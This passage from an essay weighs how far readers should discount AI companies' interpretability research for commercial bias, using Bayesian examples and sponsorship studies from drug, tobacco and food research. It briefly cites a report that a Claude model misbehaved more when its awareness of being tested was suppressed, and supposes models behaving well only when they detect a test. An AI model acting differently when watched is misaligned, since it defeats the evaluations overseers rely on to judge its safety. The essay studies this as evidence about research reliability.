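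### How much to discount, and whose work

The arguments for a default discount give better support for having one than for any particular size. In the same example, they are compatible with stopping at 79% or at 55% after the company's report. Comparisons like Bero's could supply a figure for drug trials, but that figure would reflect how drug companies choose comparators and which trials they publish. Nobody outside an AI company knows how many experiments it has abandoned. Showing that a study broke one of Wilholt's conventions also does not establish how far its result is from the truth.

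The case also applies to more people than its supporters intend. University researchers too leave failures unpublished, pick flattering examples and work without settled standards, so most interpretability research would deserve some discount. Companies differ in their money and their control over access to closed models, but that control matters much less when a company's researchers test a method on an open-weight model.

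Discounting a result until outsiders confirm it is also a problem when only the company can run the experiment, as with the first test of SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. However good the work was, the discount would last as long as the model stayed closed. That may be a reasonable way to press the company for access, but in the meantime readers would give up some of the only evidence available.

A default discount can contribute to the false reassurance it is meant to prevent. Anthropic researchers reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when they suppressed its apparent awareness of being tested. A reader who discounts all company research would give this finding less weight than the same finding from a disinterested laboratory, and so would be more inclined to think the model safe.

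## The view that the discount should depend on the claim: how to calculate it

On a third view, the discount should depend on the claim. A company usually has a motive to exaggerate good news about its own model but not bad news, whereas a default discount applies equally to both. Readers who take this view use the company's interests to estimate how likely it would be to publish a given report if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. An interest makes the report less informative to the extent that it brings these two probabilities closer together, which it may do a lot for one claim and very little for another.

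Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives interests a similar role when he asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. Interests are often among the easiest to discover. Goldman's narrow rule for using them is that a layperson may trust one expert more than a rival if she has excellent evidence that the rival is biased, no such evidence about the first expert, and no other evidence to use.

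He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. To know how far to believe a favourable conclusion, a reader would also need to know how often each group reaches one about a bad drug.

### One honest report

Bayes' rule shows how to use such chances. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

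posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how likely the reader thought the claim was before the report, and the posterior odds express how likely they should think it is afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the earlier example, a disinterested laboratory's report raised a reader's confidence from 50% to 80%, so its likelihood ratio was 4. A company's report that raised the same reader's confidence from 50% to 70% would have a ratio of about 2.3. Discounting a report means giving it a ratio closer to 1, and dismissing it means giving it a ratio of exactly 1.

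Suppose a company says that a particular feature makes its model refuse dangerous requests. A reader initially thinks the claim is 30% likely to be true. To test it, the company suppresses the feature and checks whether the model refuses less often. The test has an 80% chance of a positive result if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. These numbers are invented.

The prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, and the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1, or 8. If the company ran the test once and would have published either result, a positive report raises the odds to about 3.4, which is a probability of 77%.

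### Attempts that readers don't see

Now suppose the company makes five independent attempts, perhaps with different prompts, and reports a success if it gets at least one. If the claim is true, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. If the claim is false, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 2.4, so even a genuine success raises the reader's confidence in the claim only to 51%.

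The more attempts the company makes, the less its success shows:

| Attempts | Chance of a success if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 8.0 | 77% |
| 2 | 96% | 19% | 5.1 | 68% |
| 5 | over 99% | 41% | 2.4 | 51% |
| 10 | over 99% | 65% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 20 | over 99% | 88% | 1.1 | 33% |

Readers seldom know which row applies. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the company made one attempt and would have published either result, or that it made five and would have published only a success. A positive report should bring this reader's confidence in the claim to 60%. That is a little below the midpoint between 77% and 51% because a company with five chances is more likely to have a success to report. The report therefore raises the probability that the company was selective from 50% to 65%.

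A financial stake matters in this calculation because it makes the selective policy more likely. If the company publishes the results of all five attempts, readers can use those results and no longer need to consider the stake when estimating how many attempts went unseen. Readers who have allowed for hidden attempts in this way don't need to discount for them again, which answers Sterne's worry about double counting.

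### The same company, different claims

The five-attempt policy does much less harm when false positives are rare. Suppose the company reports a measurement that would come out positive only once in a thousand attempts if the claim were false, and the other numbers stay the same. One honest attempt would raise the reader's confidence in the claim from 30% to 99.7%, while a selective report of five attempts would raise it to 98.8%, a discount of about one percentage point.

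For a safety claim, the discount can be almost total, even if the company and its publication policy stay the same. Suppose the company claims that its model will refuse dangerous requests from real users. Its test has a 40% chance of a reassuring result even if the claim is false, because the model might behave well only when it detects a test. An honest report would raise belief in the claim from 30% to 46%, while a selective one would raise it only to 32%.

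The discount also depends on what readers already know. *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2013) shows this for attacks on a speaker's credibility. A patient whose doctor smokes has little reason to doubt the doctor's advice to quit, because the harm of smoking is well established. But an investor with no other information has good reason to doubt a tip from someone seeking money for their own company.

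In one calculation, two people hear an argument from a source they trust almost completely, then learn that the source has only a 50% chance of being reliable. If a person was undecided before hearing the argument, their confidence in the claim falls from 99.5% to 75%. If they were already 80% sure, it falls only from 99.9% to 92%. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009) predicts more generally that an argument's strength depends on the interaction between its content and the reliability of its source. A company's stake should likewise matter less when its finding agrees with a large body of outside evidence.

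People seem to reason roughly like this. Oaksford and Hahn had 32 psychology students read short dialogues, such as one about whether Ford cars drive better, and rate how strongly a character should believe the claim. The average rating was 37% when the dialogue included an attack on the person who had argued for the claim and 50% when it didn't, and the Bayesian model fitted the pattern of answers well. *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) reports similar sensitivity to probabilities in three experiments on arguments that condemn an idea because Hitler supported it. These experiments support the model as a description of how people respond to doubts about a source, but they don't show that people estimate a company's reliability correctly.

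### When the source itself may be unreliable

A report can mislead because the company hid some attempts, measured badly or described its results too generously. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, offer a more general model, designed for scientific instruments. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly accurate or no better than a random device, and the scientist doesn't know which.

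Let r be the probability that a source is reliable, and a the probability that an unreliable source reports a success whatever actually happened. With the 80% and 10% chances from the refusal example, the likelihood ratio of a positive report is:

(0.8r + a(1 − r)) / (0.1r + a(1 − r))

A commercial interest could lower r and also raise a. Suppose r is 50%. If an unreliable company would report success only 10% of the time, a positive report raises the reader's confidence in the claim from 30% to 66%. If it would report success half the time, confidence rises to 48%, and if it always would, to only 41%. Two companies that are equally likely to be unreliable should therefore get different discounts if one makes errors in both directions and the other errs towards reporting success.

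An unbroken run of reported successes can even make a company's claim less credible. If the company reports success in ten different tests of the same claim, the reader should be only 32% sure of it, compared with 41% after a single success. This is because a reliable company testing a true claim would report ten successes only about 11% of the time, whereas a company that reports success whatever the result would do so every time. Bovens and Hartmann prove more generally that a second positive report from the same doubtful source, about a different prediction of the hypothesis, can lower confidence in the hypothesis.

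Doubts about a source also limit how sure its evidence should make a reader. Oaksford and Hahn describe a source that has a 60% chance of being reliable and otherwise answers at random. An undecided listener should never become more than 80% sure of a claim on this source's word, however decisive the evidence it reports. For the reader who starts at 30%, the limit is 63%. Beyond a certain point, then, a company can gain more credibility by letting outsiders check its work than by running a more powerful experiment.

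### What a replication adds

After the company's selective report, the reader is 51% sure of the claim. An independent laboratory then runs the test once and would publish either result. A success has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the reader's confidence to 89%. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and lowers it from 51% to 19%, which is less than it was before the company published anything.

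Those figures assume that the laboratory would not repeat the company's mistakes. Suppose both teams use the same AI model to decide whether an answer is a refusal, and that model counts garbled answers as compliance. Suppressing almost any important feature could garble some answers, so the test would often seem to succeed even if the feature had nothing to do with refusal. If this raises the laboratory's chance of a false success from 10% to 50%, its positive result has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 and raises the reader's probability for the claim from 51% to 63%. If the flaw made success equally likely whether the claim was true or false, the replication would add no evidence, even if the laboratory was honest and had no conflict of interest.

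Goldman proves this point about expert agreement. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower's agreement is no further evidence for the guru's view, because the follower would have agreed even if the guru were wrong. The same is true of a follower who repeats only 80% of the guru's opinions, provided they are as likely to repeat a false one as a true one. Agreement adds evidence only when the second person had some chance of catching the first person's error, for example by running a separate experiment or checking the original reasoning for flaws.

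Goldman also warns that a whole research community can share a bias, for instance by habitually exaggerating its evidence to attract funding. University researchers who depend on interpretability's reputation may share a company's hopes for a method even if they don't take its money.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Agreement can carry information through the choice of whom to follow. If researchers adopt only methods from laboratories that have served them well, their adoption of a company's method is some evidence that the company is reliable, even if they never check the particular result. This is weaker evidence than a test, because they could adopt a method for its convenience or popularity.

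A second report from the same source can also support a claim more than a report from an independent source. In one of Bovens and Hartmann's examples, two positive reports from a single instrument raise belief in a hypothesis from 50% to 80%, while one positive report from each of two independent instruments raises it to only 77%. An unreliable instrument in this example gives a positive result just 20% of the time, so two positive results from the same instrument suggest that it works. But when the reports concern the same prediction, their formula implies that two reports from one source never raise belief more than reports from two independent sources if an unreliable source would report success more than half the time. A strong commercial interest would tend to produce this kind of unreliability.

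In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau criticises the model for treating unreliable sources as random and for comparing only full independence with full dependence. Both criticisms matter for interpretability, because a flawed steering method would probably err in the same direction each time, and most replications would share some but not all of the original's tools and assumptions.

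### When a company publishes bad news

Suppose the company runs the refusal test only once and it fails. If the company publishes every result, the failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and the reader's belief drops from 30% to 9%. If the company instead publishes only one failure in ten, the chance of seeing a failure is 0.02 if the claim is true and 0.09 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is still 0.22, because both chances are multiplied by the same one-tenth, which cancels out. Readers can therefore give a published failure its full weight, even if the company hides most of its failures.

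The same reasoning applies to good news, with a limit. If a company ran only one test, a published success is equally strong evidence whether or not the company would have hidden a failure. The success is weaker evidence when the company had several chances to get it, or when readers don't know how many chances it had.

Bovens and Hartmann's model leads to a similar conclusion about bad news. If an unreliable company would always report success, only a reliable one would report a failure, so readers should give the failure full weight even if they doubted the company beforehand. With r at 50%, good news from this company would raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 30% to 41%, while bad news would lower it to 9%. Readers who applied a flat default discount would miss most of that difference.

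The withheld share cancels out only if the decision to publish depends on the result alone, and a company may know more than it reports. Suppose it publishes 40% of its failures when the claim is true, because its other experiments look good and one failure will do little harm, but only 10% when the claim is false. The chance of seeing a published failure is then 0.08 if the claim is true and 0.09 if it is false, so seeing one lowers the reader's belief in the claim only from 30% to 28%. Readers should therefore give more weight to a failure that damages a company's main claim than to one the company presents as a minor exception.

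It can also be hard to tell whether a finding is bad news for the developer. Anthropic's finding about Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent awareness of being tested made the model look less safe, but a company that presents itself as careful may gain from seeming candid.

### What silence shows

A company's silence can also be informative. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagines a salesman who knows a product's quality and may conceal facts about it but not misstate them. If disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should assume the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Grossman (1981) makes a related argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

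Suppose readers know that the company made five attempts at the refusal test, and the company can choose whether to publish the number of successes. Three successes would raise readers' confidence in the claim from 30% to 92%, two would lower it to 23%, and one would lower it to less than 1%. A company with five successes will say so, so if it says nothing, readers can infer that it had four at most. A company with four successes would then gain by saying so, since readers would otherwise group it with companies that had fewer. The same reasoning applies to three, two and one, so only a company with no successes gains nothing by publishing its number. By this logic, when a paper reports a success but not the number of attempts, readers should suspect that the number is unflattering.

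These conditions often don't hold for AI companies. Disclosure takes researchers' time and may reveal trade secrets, such as a model's size, so a company may withhold even a result that would have helped its case.

More importantly, readers may not know whether the company ran a test at all. Suppose it would publish only a success, and readers start out 30% sure of the claim. If they are certain that the company ran the refusal test once, silence should lower their belief to 9%. If they think there is a 50% chance that it ran the test, their belief should fall to 21%, and if they think there is only a 10% chance, it should fall to 28%. Outsiders can therefore learn much more from what a company leaves out if they know which tests it has run.

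The argument can hold even when the research is done in secret. Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, models someone who investigates in secret and has a limited ability to misreport the findings. In equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other, the audience is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the investigator discovered. This result depends on the limits to misreporting and on an audience that reasons this well.

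Real audiences often fail to treat silence as bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which one player held private information and could reveal it or stay silent. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of interpretability papers rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what a company chose not to publish. A company can therefore benefit from silence that a perfectly rational reader would count against it.

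### Where the numbers come from

One objection is that nobody knows the inputs. The 80%, the 10% and the five attempts were all invented, and the table shows that changing only the number of attempts can move the answer from 77% to 33%. For a real paper, the inputs would usually be too uncertain to justify a precise discount.

Researchers could measure some of the inputs. They could find out how often the refusal test succeeds when the claim is false by suppressing many randomly chosen features and counting how often refusals fall. Track records can help people estimate reliability, and Goldman thinks they may be a layperson's best evidence about experts. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Similarly, readers can learn how often a company's claims have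 held up when outsiders were later able to test them. However, this record may overstate the company's reliability if the company takes more care over claims it knows outsiders can test.

Some conclusions hold without the missing inputs. If the 80% and 10% are right, an independent success makes the reader at least 77% sure, even if the company made so many attempts that its own report was worthless, while the reader can be no more than 43% sure after an independent failure, even if the company made a single honest attempt. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a decision-maker needs to be more than 75% sure before acting on a safety claim. The company's report is enough if the company made one attempt, but not if it made two. An independent success would be enough in either case, so the decision-maker wouldn't need to know how many attempts the company made.

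A more troubling objection is that readers will choose inputs to suit their prejudices, which Bayes' rule does not prevent. Suppose two readers each think a company has a 50% chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, would report success half the time. The first is 80% sure of the refusal claim, and the second is only 10% sure. After the same positive report, the first should think the company 57% likely to be reliable, and the second only 25%. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) discuss how people judge a message by its source and also the source by its message in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. A reader who dislikes AI companies could come to distrust them more with each positive report and feel that the evidence justified it.

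Readers can limit the damage by choosing their inputs before seeing the result and using the same inputs for everyone unless they have evidence of a difference. Someone who assumes a company made five attempts and a university laboratory made one should be able to say why. Universities leave failures unpublished too, so the possibility of hidden attempts alone doesn't justify treating companies differently.

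Readers who agree on every input may still disagree about how to model an unreliable source. Osimani and Landes compare several such models in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* and find that the choice affects how much weight agreement between results deserves. A reader who assumes a company is careless, with errors in both directions, will give its repeated successes more credit than a reader who assumes it always reports success.

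Readers who refuse to calculate a discount still make these judgements. Courts sometimes tell jurors to ignore a witness's past, so Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, tested how people revise their beliefs after an attack on a speaker's character. They found people extremely sensitive to whether the information was relevant, and thought it highly unlikely that jurors could suppress this sensitivity. Readers who try to ignore a researcher's employer may have the same difficulty. If they discount the research anyway, without stating their assumptions, nobody else can tell whether they have discounted it too much.

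## What sponsorship has done to findings in medicine and other industries

Most reports of drug trials name their funder, and trials in one area of medicine are often similar enough to compare. Researchers can therefore sort trials by funder and count how often each group's results favour the manufacturer. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of studies of industry influence published since the mid-1990s in the hundreds.

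### Seventy-five comparisons

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Bero and three colleagues, combined many of these comparisons. It included 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

When several papers had counted studies with the same property, the team pooled the counts into a risk ratio. This is the share of company-sponsored studies with the property divided by the share of other studies with it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

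| What the papers counted | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

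If half of the other studies had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 64% of company-sponsored studies did. The estimate for harms is too imprecise to be very useful. The team rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

The last ratio, 0.83, compares how often results and conclusions agreed in company-sponsored studies with how often they agreed in other studies. If they agreed in 90% of other studies, they would agree in about 75% of sponsored ones. This suggests that a sponsored paper's conclusions deserve a larger discount than its data, although only six papers examined this.

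Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company-sponsored studies and the others in how well researchers randomised patients, hid the allocation from those enrolling them, followed patients up or reported all their outcomes. The company-sponsored studies did better on blinding. The team concluded that there is an industry bias "that cannot be explained by standard 'Risk of bias' assessments".

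### Why a gap need not be a bias

The ratios alone don't establish "bias". Suppose half of all new drugs work, and a trial has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the drug works and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Independent researchers who pick drugs at random will get favourable results half the time, and each favourable result should raise a reader's confidence that the drug works from 50% to 80%.

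Now suppose a company gets favourable results 1.27 times as often, or 63.5% of the time. If it tests the same mixture of drugs and all its extra successes come from drugs that don't work, its trials have a 47% chance of success with a useless drug, and a favourable result should raise a reader's belief that the drug works to only 63%. If it instead runs equally good trials but chooses better drugs to test, 72.5% of its drugs must work, and a favourable result should make the reader 91% sure. Cochrane's ratio fits either explanation, but the first justifies a large discount and the second justifies none.

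Weak comparators, one of Sterne's main worries, could also produce the gap.

*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (2007) examined 192 trials that compared a statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, with another drug. According to a later paper that Bero co-wrote, such trials tend to favour the sponsor's product even after allowing for other risks of bias. In *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings* (2014), Naci, Dias and Ades accounted for the statin and dose used in each trial. The average change in LDL cholesterol then differed between industry and other trials by only 1.77 milligrams per decilitre, with a 95% interval from −11.12 to 7.66. They attributed the earlier discrepancies to real differences between statins and doses, though their interval is also consistent with a modest sponsorship effect in either direction.

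Other null results are weaker than they look. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covers 67 trials of bacteria and fibres added to infant formula, and reports no significant link between funding and conclusions. Yet 32 of the 40 industry-sponsored trials (80%) reached positive conclusions, compared with 7 of the 11 trials with declared non-industry funding (64%). The ratio is 1.26, almost the same as Cochrane's ratio for favourable results. With only 11 trials in the non-industry group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, but the comparison is not evidence that sponsorship had no effect.

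### The same drugs under different sponsors

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom separated the effect of the sponsor from the choice of drug by comparing trials that tested the same two treatments against each other but had different funders. The drug company Wyeth, for example, paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. Effexor did better in one of the three trials of the same two drugs that had other funding.

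Three trials are too few to draw conclusions from, so Oostrom assembled 509 published randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug counted as sponsored if its maker or marketer funded the trial, employed one of the authors or appeared in an author's declaration of interests. Oostrom compared how far each drug outperformed the same alternative when the drug was sponsored and when it wasn't.

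In sponsored trials of the antidepressant paroxetine, for example, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% on a placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is the difference between the two leads, 14 points.

Across all the pairs, sponsorship added 0.17 standard deviations to a drug's lead, about half the average lead of 0.35. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the best treatment in its trial. The effect on the lead fell to 0.10 standard deviations when Oostrom gave larger trials more weight, and for antipsychotics alone it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

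Oostrom also confirmed two seemingly innocent explanations for the results of cruder comparisons: companies tested more effective drugs than governments and academics did, and they chose weaker comparators. Neither explains the 0.17, which comes from comparing trials with the same drug and the same comparator.

Very little of the sponsorship effect seemed to come from how companies ran their trials. Dose, trial length, number of patients, and their age, sex and severity of illness together predicted only 4% of the effect, although the margin of error ran from −38% to 45%. Companies could also have influenced features that Oostrom couldn't observe, such as how closely staff monitored patients.

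Selective publication explained much more. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials. For sponsored drugs, a lead one standard deviation larger raised the chance of publication by about 15 percentage points. For other drugs, the increase was about 3 points, indistinguishable from zero.

To estimate how many more trials were missing, Oostrom used a public registry that listed 163 suitable antidepressant trials from 2006 to 2010. Results were available for only 23% of them, or roughly one in four. Oostrom then filled the gap with copies of the known unpublished trials. If each of those trials had three hidden counterparts, including them would remove about half of the sponsorship effect. If every trial in the sample had three, including them would remove about 90%. These are rough estimates, because the trials still missing may differ from the known unpublished ones.

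The timing also suggests that selective publication contributes to the sponsorship effect. In 2005 leading medical journals began to require preregistration, the public registration of a trial before it enrolls patients. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. Other rules and habits changed in the same years, so preregistration may not explain the whole drop.

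Oostrom's results help explain why Cochrane's reviewers found nothing wrong with sponsored trials when they applied the standard checks, which cannot cover unpublished trials. Sterne was therefore probably right that missing studies cause much of the bias. But a reader who has only the published trials will still overestimate how well a sponsored drug works, and so has reason to discount those trials, as Bero recommends.

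### Tobacco and sweet drinks

Sponsorship has been associated with much larger differences in review articles, whose authors choose which studies to include and how to interpret them together. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking, published from 1980 to 1995. A BMJ news item, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, reported that authors with tobacco-industry affiliations were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking is harmless. The figure is a ratio of odds rather than of probabilities. For example, the ratio would be about 88 if one group reached this conclusion 91% of the time and another 10% of the time. *Sponsored symposia on environmental tobacco smoke* (1994) reports a smaller difference, with 46% of symposium articles agreeing with the tobacco industry's position, compared with 20% of journal articles.

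Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, studied 17 systematic reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. Two of the researchers classified the reviews' conclusions without knowing who had paid for them. Five of the six conclusions from authors with food-industry ties were that the evidence did not establish a link, compared with two of the other 12. Because the numbers are small, the 95% confidence interval for this fivefold difference is wide, from 1.3 to 19. The reviews also differed in which studies they included, and their stated criteria explained only part of that variation.

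Funding from rival industries can push findings in opposite directions. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examines reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. All four reviews that received money from the sweetener industry reached favourable conclusions, and all four that received money from competing industries reached unfavourable ones.

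The same research shows how much a funding statement can miss. Of the 23 reviews without industry sponsorship, 15 still reached favourable conclusions. But when the researchers sorted reviews by their authors' financial ties, including undisclosed ones, authors with food-industry conflicts had reached favourable conclusions in 18 of 22 reviews, and authors without them in only 1 of 9. The original article misprinted the last figure as 4 of 9, an error that Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020) fixed in a published *Correction*.

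These counts don't show whether money changed anyone's mind, though in one case it apparently did. Philip Morris commissioned a review of sudden infant death syndrome from an author who at first concluded that second-hand smoke was an independent risk factor. According to *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review*, company executives persuaded the author to write instead that its role was "less well established". The author disclosed the funding but not how far the company had shaped the text. In other cases, a company may have hired someone who already agreed with it.

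### How a literature can go wrong without corrupting anyone

Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that an industry can mislead a whole field by funding or hiring researchers whose honest methods already tend to give results the industry welcomes. The resulting bias is called industrial selection.

Their main example, which Leefmann also uses, is the case of the 1980s heart drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats but killed patients. Bernard Lown, the Harvard cardiologist who proposed the theory behind the drugs, warned in 1979 that they could be dangerous and that most patients needed no treatment. His group tested drugs by counting deaths, which took years, while the researchers Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted extra heartbeats, which took days or weeks.

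Drug companies funded the cardiologists Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth recommended much the same methods before and after working with industry. With generous funding, researchers like Morganroth published a great deal, and other cardiologists asked them to write textbooks and organise conferences. Their method of counting heartbeats gradually became standard, even among researchers without industry money.

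Holman and Bruner used a simulation to check that this could happen without unconscious bias. In it, 20 scientists must decide whether a drug is better than no treatment. Patients recover 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it, so the drug does harm. But each scientist measures recovery slightly differently, and some of their methods make the drug look better than it is. The scientists share their data, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and keep testing whichever option they think is better.

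In the model, scientists occasionally leave, and each newcomer adopts the methods of someone already in the field, most likely one of the scientists who run the most trials. A company funds extra trials for any scientist whose method makes the drug's success rate look high enough, for example above 48%. The funding never changes a scientist's methods or judgement, but it still made the community less likely to settle on the truth, and larger grants made this worse. When all the scientists used the same method, the company had nobody to select, so its money had no such effect.

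Independent funding did not necessarily help. When a public agency funded the most productive scientists, it often gave more money to those the company had already made productive. The community did better when the agency ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity.

The simulation shows that the process is possible, but not how often it happens. It also makes selection easy, because the simulated company knows exactly how each scientist's method will turn out. Real companies have to guess from past work, although the heart-drug manufacturers evidently guessed well enough for selection to work.

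A company can also combine industrial selection with selective publicity. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) models how industry propaganda affects policy makers. In the model, a company can do better by spreading other scientists' favourable results than by producing its own biased research. If it has also funded scientists whose methods suit it, it has more favourable results to spread.

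*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) applies the idea to technology companies. An AI company could select interpretability researchers through hiring as well as grants. If it preferred people who look for understandable features over people who look for cases where such explanations fail, the published work would make models look more understandable than they are, even if every employee reported honestly. If many of these papers agreed, a reader would be wrong to count each as a separate confirmation. Showing that this has happened would require evidence that the preferred methods give more favourable results than the neglected ones.

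### When companies were the more cautious side

Bero co-wrote the Cochrane review, the passive-smoking study and the research on sweetened drinks, and her reputation is tied to whether funding counts as a source of bias. Readers who discount drug companies' research should, for the same reason, want other researchers to confirm her findings. Oostrom's study, which uses different methods, provides some confirmation.

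Bero's group has also published a result in the opposite direction. Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues (2014), in *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, combined animal experiments on whether statins reduce the build-up of fat in arteries. The average benefit was about 2 standard deviations in studies without industry money and about 0.7 in studies with it. The gap remained when they compared only studies with blinding, or only studies that accounted for every animal.

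Krauth and colleagues suggest that a company's interest changes as a drug moves towards the market. If animal studies make a useless drug look good, the company may waste a lot of money on human trials. Once those trials begin, a favourable result helps it to win approval and sell the drug. The data are too thin to confirm this, as industry alone funded only three of the 63 studies. Even in these animal studies, 18 of the 19 industry-backed papers drew conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 that declared only other funding, although the industry-backed papers measured smaller effects.

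The drug company Amgen had a similar reason to want the truth about early research. In 2012 Glenn Begley, its former head of cancer research, and the cancer researcher Lee Ellis reported in *Nature* that Amgen's scientists had tried to confirm the findings of 53 landmark papers before building drug programmes on them, and had succeeded with six. Much of the original research came from universities, so the result is a reason not to treat academic work as a reliable standard for judging companies.

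The Amgen article does not show that company research is more reliable than academic research, because Amgen did not run the same test on a matching set of company papers. Its scientists also chose papers that reported something new, and new findings fail to replicate more often. The article did not identify the 53 papers, so outsiders could not check the count, and anyone who cites it against academics is relying on a company's account of its own unpublished experiments.

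### From drug trials to interpretability

Drug trials are a poor guide to how much to discount interpretability research. Oostrom could calculate a sponsorship effect because psychiatrists largely agree on how to measure success. About 85% of the antidepressant data used the same depression scale, and a patient counted as responding if their score fell by at least half. Interpretability researchers have no such standard endpoint. They may report how well labels fit a model's features, how closely a method reconstructs the model's internal activity, or how steering changes its behavior.

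Without a common measure, nobody can calculate how much better a method looks when its inventor's employer tests it. Researchers also have more freedom to choose a flattering measure, so the effect of sponsorship could be larger than in medicine. Oostrom makes a related point about psychiatric drugs, whose effects doctors rate on subjective scales that leave more leeway than laboratory tests.

The lack of a registry for interpretability research matters just as much. Oostrom could discover that three-quarters of registered antidepressant trials had no available results only because the trials were publicly listed. Readers of interpretability research therefore cannot measure selective publication, the largest source of sponsorship bias in Oostrom's study, though they have no reason to assume it is absent.

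Competition between drug makers also let Oostrom compare trials of the same two drugs funded by sponsors with opposing interests. Wyeth, for example, wanted Effexor to beat Prozac, and Eli Lilly wanted the opposite. The sponsorship effect was 83% of the average lead when Oostrom compared company-funded trials only with one another, and 39% when the comparison included trials without industry funding. A study of features inside Claude doesn't compare it with a rival product, and OpenAI cannot run the same experiment hoping for the opposite result. Rival interpretability methods could allow a similar comparison if their inventors tested them against each other on an open-weight model.

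Interpretability is in some ways closer to laboratory science than to drug trials, and there is less evidence about how sponsorship affects laboratory science. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (2013) notes that researchers knew less about how industry money affects basic research, but calls the existing evidence "not reassuring".

The direction of the bias is the hardest finding to carry over from medicine to AI. A drug company running a late-stage trial clearly wants its drug to win. An AI company might welcome evidence that its model is safe, evidence that its researchers can detect danger, or an accurate answer that helps engineers fix a fault. A reader who assumed that companies always exaggerate would have guessed wrong about the animal studies of statins, marking down the industry-funded estimates when they were already the lower ones.

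## What AI companies stand to gain, and how that could shape their papers

An AI company can have conflicting interests in interpretability research. A reassuring result could help it with regulators, customers and investors. A striking one could attract recruits and publicity, and an accurate one could help its engineers check its models.

### Which results a developer wants

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that businesses keep AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical jobs because nobody can fully limit its mistakes, and that laws require mortgage lenders to explain their decisions. He says Anthropic will therefore try to use interpretability "to create a unique advantage" in industries that value explanations. This gives the company a commercial reason to want its explanations to look dependable.

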